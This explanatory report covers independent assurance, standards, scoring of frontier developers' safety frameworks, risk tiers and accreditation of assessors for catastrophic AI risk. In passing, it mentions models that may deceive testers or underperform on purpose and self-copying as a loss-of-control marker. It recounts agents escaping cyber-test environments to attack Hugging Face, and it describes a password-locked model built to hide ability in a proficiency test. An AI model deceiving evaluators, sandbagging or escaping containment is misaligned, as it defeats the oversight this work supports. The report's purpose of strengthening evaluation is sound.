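# Standards and a Registry of Assessors, Methods and Tools for Catastrophic AI Risk

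## What AI risk assurance is and who takes part

AI risk assurance is the practice of having someone outside an AI company check the company's claims about the dangers of its systems and report the result so that other people can act on it. Accountants do something similar for company finances, and testing laboratories do it for household appliances. The practice is new for the most capable AI systems, and the organisations that do it have no common set of rules. Andrew Freedman, an advocate of independent verification, estimates in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there are a few dozen such organisations worldwide.

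A catastrophic AI risk is the risk that an AI system will cause or enable mass death or comparable damage, for example through biological weapons, cyberattack or loss of human control. California's 2025 statute SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The statute excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, such as a microbiology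 textbook. Illinois lawmakers have since followed the California and New York definitions closely, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the time. California sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations in training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead sets it by performance, at no more than a year behind the best existing systems, because capability is more directly related to risk.

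### One claim, from test to registry

Suppose a developer about to release a model states that it gives no serious help in making a biological weapon. This is a safety claim, a specific statement that evidence could support or refute. Several activities can follow such a claim, and people in the field mix up their names. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN complains in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that with terms like "AI audit" it is "almost impossible to know what we're actually talking about".

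The first step is an evaluation, in which the developer or an outsider asks the model questions about laboratory protocols and scores its answers. The score is weak evidence of risk until someone has argued that the questions cover the hard steps in making a weapon and that a high score reflects more than good general knowledge of biology.

An audit has a wider scope. The auditor checks the developer's claims, systems and practices against criteria. Under the vocabulary in the international standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), someone has to define those criteria before the audit begins. For the biological claim, an auditor might ask whether the developer ran the tests that its own policy calls for, whether its staff tried hard enough to bring out the model's full ability (known as elicitation), and whether the model on sale is the one they tested.

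Assurance is the conclusion that an independent assessor draws from such evidence for people who could not examine it themselves. The biological claim contains two claims. The first, that the model scored below a threshold in last month's tests, is a matter of record that an assessor can confirm as true. The second is a forecast that the model will give no serious help to any of its future users. ISO/IEC have the assessor confirm the truthfulness of claims about results already obtained, but only the plausibility of claims about an intended future use. A careful assurance report on a frontier model would make the same distinction.

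Certification is an assessor's statement that a product, an organisation or a person meets a standard. A certificate for the biological claim would have little to refer to at present, since the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, acknowledges a lack of technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities. What a developer can obtain is a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, points out that such a certificate tells outsiders about the company's policies and procedures and nothing about how its model behaves. (Shea Brown runs BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems, so he has a stake in the alternative he recommends.)

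Accreditation is a check on the assessor rather than the model. An authoritative body finds that the assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in a specified kind of work, so accreditation for testing cyberattack skills would not be evidence of competence in biology. Registration is weaker because it means only that a name is on an official list, and the keeper of the list may not have tested anything.

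### Five roles

IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international auditing board's standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements, sets out five roles in an assurance engagement. Each has a rough counterpart at a frontier developer today.

| Role | Task | Who fills it today |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Answers for the thing under examination | The developer |
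| Measurer or evaluator | Measures that thing against the criteria | Usually the developer's own testing team, sometimes an outside assessor |
| Engaging party | Agrees the terms of the work | Usually the developer |
| Practitioner | Gathers evidence and gives a conclusion | An outside assessor, often a nonprofit |
| Intended users | Make decisions on the strength of the result | Customers, governments, insurers, investors and the public |

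One party can hold several roles, but under the standard the practitioner cannot also be the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user. The developer may hire the practitioner, but it cannot be the only intended user. This last rule excludes much of AI testing. If a developer pays biologists to probe its model and keeps their findings to itself, the public gains no assurance from their work, however good it may be. Government testing also fits the standard awkwardly, because an institute that tests a model to advise its own ministers is arguably both the practitioner and an intended user.

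The standard also covers two types of engagement. In an attestation engagement, someone else, usually the developer, does the measuring and the practitioner checks the result. In a direct engagement, the practitioner does the measuring.

How far do today's assessors fill the practitioner's role? Only by analogy, I would have to say of most of them if accountants' rules applied:

 the IAASB standard presupposes a code of ethics and a system of quality control at least as demanding as those of professional accountants, and AI assessors have no shared equivalent. The standard also presupposes suitable criteria, which Brown lists as relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "Serious help" does not yet qualify. Somebody first has to decide whom the model might be helping, a novice or a trained virologist, and what they could have managed with a search engine alone.

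### Why the developer's word is not enough

Developers test their own models extensively and know them better than anyone else, but Brundage and colleagues see weaknesses in relying on this testing. A company's staff may fail to foresee how its system could cause harm in the outside world, and a close-knit team tends to dismiss its own doubts. The company also wants to release quickly and hold its market position, so its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow a test or approve a model early. In the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, commercial pressure overrode safety concerns under a regulatory system that left too much of the certification to the manufacturer.

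There is also some direct evidence from AI, where government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems before release and the developers then fixed them. These cases show that outsiders can catch problems, but not how often they do or whether the developers would have caught the same ones a little later. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out assessments and would gain from more demand for them. The argument about incentives still seems sound, because even when a developer acts in good faith, a customer or a minister cannot tell an honest self-assessment from a flattering one.

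For the biological claim, it would be reckless for developers to publish everything. A full account of which weapon-making steps the model can explain, and which prompts get past its safeguards, would help people trying to build such weapons. California's SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect public safety, security and trade secrets. Most readers could not interpret the raw material anyway. Brundage and colleagues add that some dangerous systems may never leave the company, so tests of public products would miss them. Outputs alone are also a poor guide, because more capable models may deceive their testers or underperform on purpose. These problems do not excuse the present level of disclosure, and Brundage and colleagues think that developers could and should publish more.

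### What developers want from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum assigns three functions to third-party assessments.

- **Confirmation** stays within the developer's own approach. An assessor might rerun the biological tests, examine whether they measure weapon-making ability or just microbiology, or read through the whole argument from test results to the decision to release. An assessor who only reads documents will miss mistakes in how the developer ran the tests.
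- **Robustness** means that the assessor brings different methods. These include deliberate attacks on the safeguards, such as asking about a dangerous compound in an unusual notation. The results depend heavily on the skill of the testers.
- **Supplementation** means lending the developer expertise or staff that it lacks, for instance biosecurity specialists who design a test for internal use.

The Forum has not formally mapped these functions onto auditing terms, but they correspond fairly closely. If the findings reach somebody besides the developer, confirmation resembles an attestation engagement and robustness work resembles a direct engagement. Supplementation is closer to consulting. A developer could therefore report extensive "third-party involvement" without giving outsiders anything to rely on. The Forum also leaves the timing and depth of assessments to developers, which is unsurprising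 because its members are developers.

### Who does the assessing

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit best known for measuring how well models carry out long tasks, including AI research, without human help. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Transluce is a nonprofit that does AI research and works on the governance of evaluations. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, develops standards for audits of frontier developers, and Miles Brundage wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* there. The AI Evaluator Forum is a trade group for assessors. Its voluntary standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are the government bodies that test models before release.

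People disagree about whether governments should do most of this work. Brundage and colleagues think they should not, because public agencies struggle to hire and keep the necessary specialists and to match the industry's pace. They want private auditors to do it under public supervision, as in finance. They judged that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. However, they count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at the lowest of their proposed levels.

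Demand for AI risk assurance grew quickly in 2026. After a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved, some of them during testing, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would work more with outside evaluators, and Anthropic announced the first evaluators embedded in a developer. In July the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California's and New York's frontier AI laws had no such requirement at the time, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California also passed laws on AI auditors. NPR reported that at the end of September executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document with a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

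### How the parts depend on one another

Brown told Fathom that clients looking for an auditor now "can't really tell who's legitimate", and he would build accreditation first. In his own essay, though, he calls suitable criteria the most valuable thing to work on. Criteria should come first, because an accreditor cannot test competence at a job that nobody has defined. A standard therefore has to define "serious help" before anyone can say who is qualified to look for it.

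A competent assessor then needs access. A biologist who can query only the public version of the model, which still refuses some requests, learns something about the safeguards but little about the model's underlying capabilities. Access also limits which methods the assessor can use, and the method has to measure the hard part of weapon-making. Software usually runs the method, and a fault in it can make the score wrong without anyone noticing. The assessor has to state in the report which model it covers and under what conditions, because a change to the system can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks, as Brundage and colleagues warn.

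A registry lets a buyer or an official check whether the assessor holds a current accreditation for biology, and whether anyone has since found a fault in the method or the tool. Information also has to flow in the other direction. *Mapping the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, an overview by Resaro, a company that sells assurance, describes lessons from oversight and monitoring feeding into new methods and frameworks. If a testing tool turns out to be faulty, every report that relied on it has to be rechecked, and people can find those reports only if assessors name their tools and someone keeps the list up to date.

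## Standards that assessors check against

An assessor can check a developer against a standard only if two competent people, given the same evidence, would reach the same verdict. A criterion that allows this names the exact model, safeguard or company practice under examination, sets a threshold, lists the evidence the assessor must see, and gives a rule for reaching a verdict, including when the evidence is unclear.

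The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar approach in its outline *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), where testing means measuring defined characteristics of an object by a specified and repeatable procedure. In NIST's example of a badly chosen test subject, an organisation wants to know whether its AI system is secure but examines only the model. Its findings do not describe the system's security because they leave out the infrastructure around the model. NIST also notes that some objectives may never become fully testable, such as those involving heavily debated questions of ethical behaviour. An assessor can offer only a judgement on these, and a good standard would mark them as matters of judgement.

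### Rewriting one line of a safety framework

A developer's safety framework is its own policy for finding and limiting catastrophic risks. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework set a target for the safeguards on models at a level it called ASL-3. People with realistic access and resources should be "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit information" that "greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophic harm" compared with other available tools. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes this target and gives it 50%, compared with 75% for OpenAI's equivalent and 10% for Meta's aim of reducing risk to "moderate levels". Anthropic issued a new version of its framework in February 2026.

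Even so, it leaves nearly everything to the reader. How unlikely is "highly unlikely"? Does one success in twenty count as consistent? An assessor who wanted to pass the model could do so, and so could one who wanted to fail it. For biological weapons, an auditable version might look like this (the numbers are invented for illustration):

- The subject is the release version of the model with the safeguards that ordinary customers get. The testers have a biology degree, no experience with weapons, two weeks and $10,000 each.
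- The threshold is that fewer than 1% of such testers get the model to explain a step, from a sealed list, that a comparison group with search engines and textbooks could not work out.
- The evidence consists of complete logs, the graders' marks, the recruitment records and proof that the tested version is the one on sale.
- The model passes only if the results show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. An unclear result counts as a failure, and after a failure the developer withholds the model until it has repaired the safeguards and repeated the test.

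To check the promise with 95% confidence, an assessor would have to rule out a true success rate of 1% or more. This takes 299 testers if all of them fail (the smallest n for which 0.99^n is no higher than 0.05) and 473 if one succeeds. Few companies would want to pay for that many two-week trials. Counting conversations instead of people would be much cheaper, but it would measure something different. An attacker who starts 100 separate conversations, each with an independent 1% chance of success, gets through with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Safeguards that most persistent attackers would beat could therefore meet a "1%" criterion if it were applied per conversation. Anthropic's original sentence does not specify whether to count people or conversations.

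The rewritten criterion still has gaps. It does not establish that the sealed list covers the right steps, which requires validating the method. It also does not justify choosing 1% rather than 0.1%, which depends on how much risk is acceptable.

### Criteria that the developers wrote

The developers' own frameworks are probably the most specific criteria an assessor can find for catastrophic risk. Stelling and colleagues count twelve companies that promised a framework around the 2024 AI Seoul Summit and then published one. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had promised one but not published it, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had done neither. Most of the twelve frameworks cover two to four kinds of risk, usually from among cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

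The frameworks combine outcome standards, such as the level of capability at which a developer needs stronger safeguards, with process standards, such as who approves a release. OpenAI has one of the few numerical thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is met when a generation's worth of progress (such as the step from its model o1 to o3) takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. An assessor could check most of this once someone had defined what counts as a generation.

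Stelling and colleagues scored the commitments in the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, grouped into four dimensions that count equally. Risk identification covers finding known and unknown risks and working out how each could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show that it has passed that limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards and later monitoring. Risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks the people making them.

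For each company and criterion, a researcher chose one of seven scores between 0% (no mention) and 100% (exemplary), with 50% for a structured approach that still has important gaps. Two colleagues then reviewed all the scores for consistency. A phrase like "we may consider" earned less than "we will". The criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so a low score means that a framework falls short of those industries, which have had decades to develop theirs. These are the results in the version of April 2026:

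| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
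| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best provisions combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The bottom row shows the score a hypothetical company would get if it copied the best provision any company had for each criterion. (The study's main results table gives 51% overall, apparently because it repeats OpenAI's 28% for risk analysis instead of using the combined best of 39%.) Companies could therefore triple the median score by adopting provisions that already exist.

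The twelve companies scored lowest on the parts that an assessor needs most. Eight of them scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds for dangerous capability, and typically wrote of "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift would count as meaningful. No company scored above 10% on numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which attackers get past them. The companies did better on procedures for deciding whether to release a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%.

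The scores rate what a company's framework says, not what the company does. A company with careful but unpublished practices scores badly if its framework is short, and a company can score well while breaking its commitments. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the customary report on a model and its tests. A company also gets credit for having a threshold even if it is too high to catch anything.

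The ranking is not very reliable either. One point separates Anthropic from OpenAI, and the scorers had to judge many borderline passages. They put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which also looks at companies' wider safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped G42 write the framework that came third. Anthropic's score is for its 2025 policy, which has since been replaced. The finding that nearly every company is vague about numbers is much more reliable than the ranking, and readers can check it because Stelling and colleagues published the passages and reasoning behind all 780 scores. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) had also broken broad criteria down into indicators, but it did not grade any company.

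### Criteria from outside the companies

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the closest thing to an outside standard for catastrophic AI risk. Three independent experts appointed by the Commission, Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, chaired its drafting groups. The Code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. In 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as the clearest account yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

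The chapter's requirements are mostly about process. A signatory commits to writing criteria for the risks it will accept, determining whether its model meets them, and using the result to decide whether to proceed with developing, releasing or using the model. It also commits to safety measures throughout the model's life and to adequate cybersecurity for the model and the infrastructure it runs on. Signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

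METR (2025) has turned these demands into a template for developers to fill in, with sections on identifying risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable and putting safeguards in place. Another METR template covers cyber offence, CBRN risk, loss of control and harmful manipulation, along with safety margins and reassessment after material changes to a model. The templates may not match the Code at every point, but they show how much a compliant framework has to cover. The Code addresses catastrophic risk directly and requires developers to decide whether it is acceptable. But the developer still chooses the threshold against which an assessor would check that decision.

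ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for an AI management system, which ISO describes as the connected parts of an organisation that set policies and objectives for AI, and the processes for achieving them. It comes from SC 42, the joint AI committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, and dates from December 2023, according to the certification company DQS. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* lists requirements for leadership, planning and performance evaluation, among others, and controls for data quality, impact assessment and human oversight.

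These requirements cover process and are not specific to catastrophic risk. The standard suits organisations of any size in any industry, so a hospital and a frontier developer could hold the same certificate. The standard could help an assessor establish that a developer has a working procedure for approving releases.

NIST's work on testing may eventually reach the same committee, SC 42. NIST writes "zero drafts", which are detailed preliminary texts prepared with public input, so that the official standards bodies have something to start from. Dunietz, who leads the NIST group responsible for the scheme, presents it in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* as preparation for formal standard-setting. NIST plans to submit the testing draft to INCITS/AI, the American committee that takes part in SC 42. If SC 42 adopts it, NIST will have no more say over the final standard than any other contributor.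 On 30 July 2026 NIST still listed the testing draft as an outline, while a companion draft on documentation had reached its first full public version.

The outline is also a process standard. It would help an organisation define its objectives, choose suitable methods and report how uncertain the results are. It lists preventing injury and deliberate misuse among the typical concerns, but does not treat catastrophic risk separately. NIST left out specific technical methods because it considers the field to be changing too fast for them. It took a similar approach in a separate draft from August 2026, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). That draft gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations instead of one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

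In comments on the outline, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) argued that such general advice is not enough for advanced general-purpose AI models and asked for an appendix of separate guidance. It compared these models with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, whose developers can list in advance what might go wrong because it accepts one kind of input and gives one kind of answer. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong with a model that answers questions on any subject, including some whose answers could help an attacker. Testers therefore have to begin with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and by what steps, and they need virologists or security specialists to help write it. The Forum also wanted the standard to separate a model from the system around it, since safeguards can change how the whole system behaves.

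The argument from the X-ray program is good, and it helps explain why a standard for every kind of AI is of so little use for catastrophic risk. The Forum's proposed remedy deserves more suspicion, because the Forum wants the guidance to draw on its own technical reports, which rest on the expertise and consensus of its member companies. If NIST copied those reports without requiring more, the companies' current practices would become the standard.

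The Forum's request for tests of marginal risk shows the danger. Marginal risk is the extra risk a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. Discounting help that anyone can find in a textbook makes sense, but if the other tools include rival AI models, each new model may look harmless beside the last. Stelling and colleagues found clauses at both OpenAI and Anthropic that let the company weigh its safeguards against those of competitors. They warn that such comparisons could weaken standards across the industry. A standard could avoid this by fixing the baseline, for example at what a person could do without any frontier model.

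### Acceptable risk and the Oxford tiers

None of these documents sets an acceptable level of catastrophic risk. The companies come closest when they describe the size of the harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI uses a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. Neither company gives a probability, so these figures don't show how much risk it accepts. Stelling and colleagues found no framework that combined severity with probability and none that documented a process for choosing a risk tolerance.

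Part of the difficulty is measurement. Suppose a standard allowed each system a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. To confirm with 95% confidence that a system met this limit, using experience alone, assessors would need about 3,000 system-years of operation from comparable systems without a catastrophe. They would have to estimate the risk by modelling instead, and for some risks the margin of error would be very large.

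The other part is political. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, argue that governments and public deliberation should determine how much risk a society accepts, and that companies now decide this by default. They point out that the public bears the combined risk from all developers. If ten systems each had an independent 0.1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance would be about 1% a year, and no single developer's framework would show that total.

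Their proposal came out of a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened. It would sort AI systems by expected harm into common risk tiers, perhaps "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", and fix the required response to each tier in advance. They prefer to base the tiers on two numbers, the probability of a harm and its severity. In their example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable.

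They think cybersecurity is the best place to start. The field has mature methods and a system for reporting incidents, and minor harms will probably appear before major ones because attackers will exploit weak systems first. Where the tiers can't be defined by numbers, they would be defined by scenarios, with the full scenario as the top tier and partial versions lower down. For loss of control, a lower tier might begin when a model copies itself to another machine during a test. If scenarios don't work either, assessors would use capability tests. Most companies already rely on these tests, although they show only the minimum a model can do and don't measure how likely anyone is to misuse it.

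Before training, developers would classify a system by its planned computing power and data. They would classify it again during training, before release, and after release if attackers or tools improved. A safety buffer would allow for error in the tests. If a tier began at a score of 20% and the test could be wrong by five points, a model that scored 17% would go into that tier. The buffers would be larger for more dangerous tiers.

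Caputo and colleagues leave open how safeguards should bring a system down a tier. One option is a risk budget, which lets the developer choose any mix of safeguards that reduces the estimated risk enough and so favors cheap, effective ones. Another is for a regulator to require certain safeguards whatever they cost. The second would be much easier for an assessor to check, because confirming that a developer has installed a safeguard takes less work than confirming that it cuts the risk by a tenth.

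The memo offers a common format in which governments could write down a decision about cut-offs and assessors could check it, but it does not say where the cut-offs should lie. It suggests surveys of the people affected as one place to start, and it postpones weighing benefits against risks until someone can measure both. Campos, Murray and Henry Papadatos worked on both the memo and the scoring study, so the two are not independent support for the value of explicit numbers.

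### Whether to write standards now

The people NIST consults want AI standards soon, and they want many kinds of experts to help write them. NIST acknowledges that it is hard to do both. A disagreement about whether the field is ready for standards underlies this tension.

One argument for waiting to set a standard is that current frameworks score poorly. Even the best provisions on risk analysis, combined, score only 39%. If a committee wrote today's median framework into a standard, "meaningful uplift" would become official language, and companies could comply without improving. Developers would also keep running the approved tests after better ones appeared.

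But in the meantime, assessors have to check companies against rules that the companies can rewrite. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. By then xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. An assessor who checked the model against the final text would have had no breach to report. The law can make this worse, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A company that makes precise commitments therefore takes on a risk that a competitor with vaguer ones avoids.

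The case for starting now is stronger for governance criteria than for thresholds for dangerous capability. The best governance provisions combined already score 75%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because companies can borrow from older industries. A standard can require a named person who answers for each risk, an internal audit, or a published reason whenever a company weakens a commitment, all without new science. Capability thresholds are less mature, and a number set in 2026 could be wrong within a year.

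A standard could still require every developer to state its subject, threshold, evidence and decision rule, and leave the values to an annex that a committee revises on a set date. Developers could fill in lenient numbers at first, but outsiders would at least see them, compare them between companies and notice when one changed.

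## Testing and accrediting assessors

A precise criterion is of little use if assessors lack the skill to apply it. Suppose two firms run the same hacking tasks on a model. One firm's experienced penetration testers notice that the model keeps failing because a tool in the test environment is broken, and they fix the tool. The other firm records the failures and reports that the model is harmless. Both firms followed the test procedure, and a customer or insurer comparing their reports could not tell which to believe.

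Older industries usually rely on accreditation. Bodies such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States accredit assessors and keep checking them for as long as the accreditation lasts.

### From application to suspension

The applicant first states its scope, which covers what it will test, for which property and by which methods. The scope must be specific, so a laboratory can apply for accreditation in measuring lead in drinking water but not in "water safety". An AI assessor could apply for accreditation in testing cyberattack skill, and the accreditation body would first have to decide whether it could find examiners who understand such tests.

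The examiners then read the applicant's procedures, its evidence that the methods work, its training records, and its rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest. They want to know, for instance, whether two employees would run a test the same way, and what happens to old reports when someone finds a bug in the software.

The examiners also watch the staff carry out a test, because documents don't show whether anyone follows them. During this witnessed assessment, they question the staff and trace figures in finished reports back to the raw logs. An examiner might see that a time limit has cut off half of a model's attempts, and wait to find out whether the tester notices.

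The applicant also takes part in proficiency tests. An organiser sends the same item, such as a water sample with a known amount of lead, to several laboratories and compares their answers. (ISO/IEC 17043 is the standard for organisers.) The usual score is

z = (x − X) / σ

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the reference value and σ is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. A z between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, a z of 3 or more in either direction is a failure, and anything in between is a warning. If the sample contains 10 micrograms of lead per litre and σ is 1, a laboratory that reports 13.5 has a z of 3.5 and needs to find out what went wrong.

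Once the applicant has corrected its faults, people who took no part in the assessment decide whether to accredit it. If they do, the accreditation body then monitors the laboratory. ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, allows an accreditation cycle of up to five years and requires the body to assess a sample of the scope at least every two years. If the laboratory fails a proficiency test, loses a key specialist or leaves a fault uncorrected, the body can suspend its accreditation for all or part of the scope. The laboratory must then stop presenting that work as accredited until it has corrected the problem. If it never does, the body withdraws the accreditation.

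### The accreditor and the choice of standard

Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN told Fathom that accreditors oversee the audit firms to ensure that "everyone is playing the game by the right rules". Accreditors must themselves follow ISO/IEC 17011, which forbids an accreditation body from offering the services it accredits. The government institutes, AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States, probably know more about testing frontier models than any accreditation body, but this rule would prevent them from accrediting other testers while they test models themselves. They could still lend examiners to an accreditation body.

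Which standard the accreditation body applies depends on the assessor's work.

| Standard | Kind of work | Example at a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Laboratory testing | Measuring how many cyberattack tasks a model completes |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection, which can rest on professional judgement | Examining whether the installed safeguards meet stated security requirements |
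| ISO/IEC 17029 | Validating and verifying claims | Checking the developer's statement that a model scored below a threshold |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 with ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifying AI management systems | Certifying the developer to ISO/IEC 42001 |

One organisation may need several of these. METR's list of its work for 2026 includes evaluations of new models before release, which are tests. It also includes a three-week attack by a METR staff member on Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents, which is closer to inspection, and reviews of sections of Anthropic's risk reports, which come closest to verifying claims. Skill at one kind of work would be weak evidence of skill at the others.

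ISO/IEC 17029 suits safety claims well because it distinguishes past results from forecasts. But it is a general framework that needs a separate programme of detailed rules for each field, and there is no agreed programme for catastrophic AI risk.

The chain is most complete for AI management systems. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers certifiers of management systems in general, and ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) adds requirements specific to AI, including what auditors must know. However, *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study of AI assurance as a profession, reports an auditor's view that a company could meet some criteria of ISO/IEC 42001 with hardly any effort or with an enormous amount. Accreditation makes certifiers more likely to apply such criteria correctly, but it does not make the criteria stricter.

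### Why frontier AI is a poor fit

A chemist can prepare a water sample with exactly 10 micrograms of lead per litre, but nobody knows the true cyberattack ability of a frontier model. The best available figure is the highest score anyone has obtained so far, which a better tester may beat. Developers also change or retire the models behind their services, so two laboratories testing a month apart may not have tested the same thing. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, stay the same, but they are usually less capable than the models that most need testing. AI agents make these problems worse because they can encounter so many different situations. Shea Brown of BABL AI told Fathom that with agents it is "very, very difficult to do a repeatable test".

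A realistic proficiency test in biology would also be dangerous, because the organiser would have to send weapon-making steps to every participant, including the incompetent ones the test is meant to find. The organiser could instead use harmless tasks that require similar skills, but would then have to show that performance on them predicts performance on the dangerous ones.

AI agents can escape from the isolated environments used for cyber tests. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* recounts how OpenAI's agents did so in 2026 and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face over several days. Examiners should therefore check how well an assessor's test network is isolated before they watch the assessor start a model. They should also check the assessor's ordinary security. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys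 for running public models, and that in a later incident attackers systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information. An assessor that holds unreleased models or working attack methods is a more attractive target.

Methods also become outdated faster than the accreditation cycle allows for. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete about half the time. Estimating it requires some tasks that are too hard for the model, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest ones METR had. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The previous leading model, released only two months earlier, had an estimated horizon half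 as long. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". An accreditation body that approved a method in January and reviewed it two years later could find that the method had been uninformative for most of that time.

Accreditation bodies have a partial remedy called a flexible scope. They approve a laboratory's procedure for changing and revalidating its methods, and the laboratory can then update a test without applying again. This would suit AI, but it leaves more to the assessor's judgement and so calls for more frequent proficiency tests.

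### An illustration for cyber capability

Everything in this example is invented, including the numbers. An assessor applies for accreditation with the following scope:

- **Activity:** laboratory testing under ISO/IEC 17025.
- **Subject:** AI models with access to software tools, with or without safeguards.
- **Property:** the share of tasks in which a model, without human help, finds and exploits a flaw in a simulated network of up to 20 machines.
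- **Range:** tasks that take a skilled person between 1 and 40 hours.
- **Method:** version 4.2 of the assessor's procedure, with ten attempts at each task and at least 150 staff-hours of elicitation.
- **Exclusions:** industrial control systems, phishing, forecasts of real-world damage, and opinions on whether the developer should release the model.
- **Expiry:** after 12 months, or as soon as any model solves more than 80% of the hardest quarter of the tasks.

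The exclusions stop a developer from presenting the assessor's report as accredited evidence that its model could not attack a power grid. The expiry rule deals with a problem METR had with Claude Opus 4.6, which solved nearly all the hard tasks. Once a model does that, the assessor has to find harder tasks before issuing another accredited report.

The organiser of the proficiency test has no model of known ability, so it makes one. It takes an open-weight model that solves 60% of a sealed set of 50 tasks and trains it to fail them unless the prompt contains a password. Ten assessors receive the model without the password and have three weeks to recover as much of the hidden ability as they can through prompting, tools or further training. The organiser sets X at 60% and σ at 5 percentage points.

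The error due to chance has to be small compared with σ. With one attempt at each task, the standard error could be as large as √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 points. Ten attempts at each task would reduce that to about 2 points.

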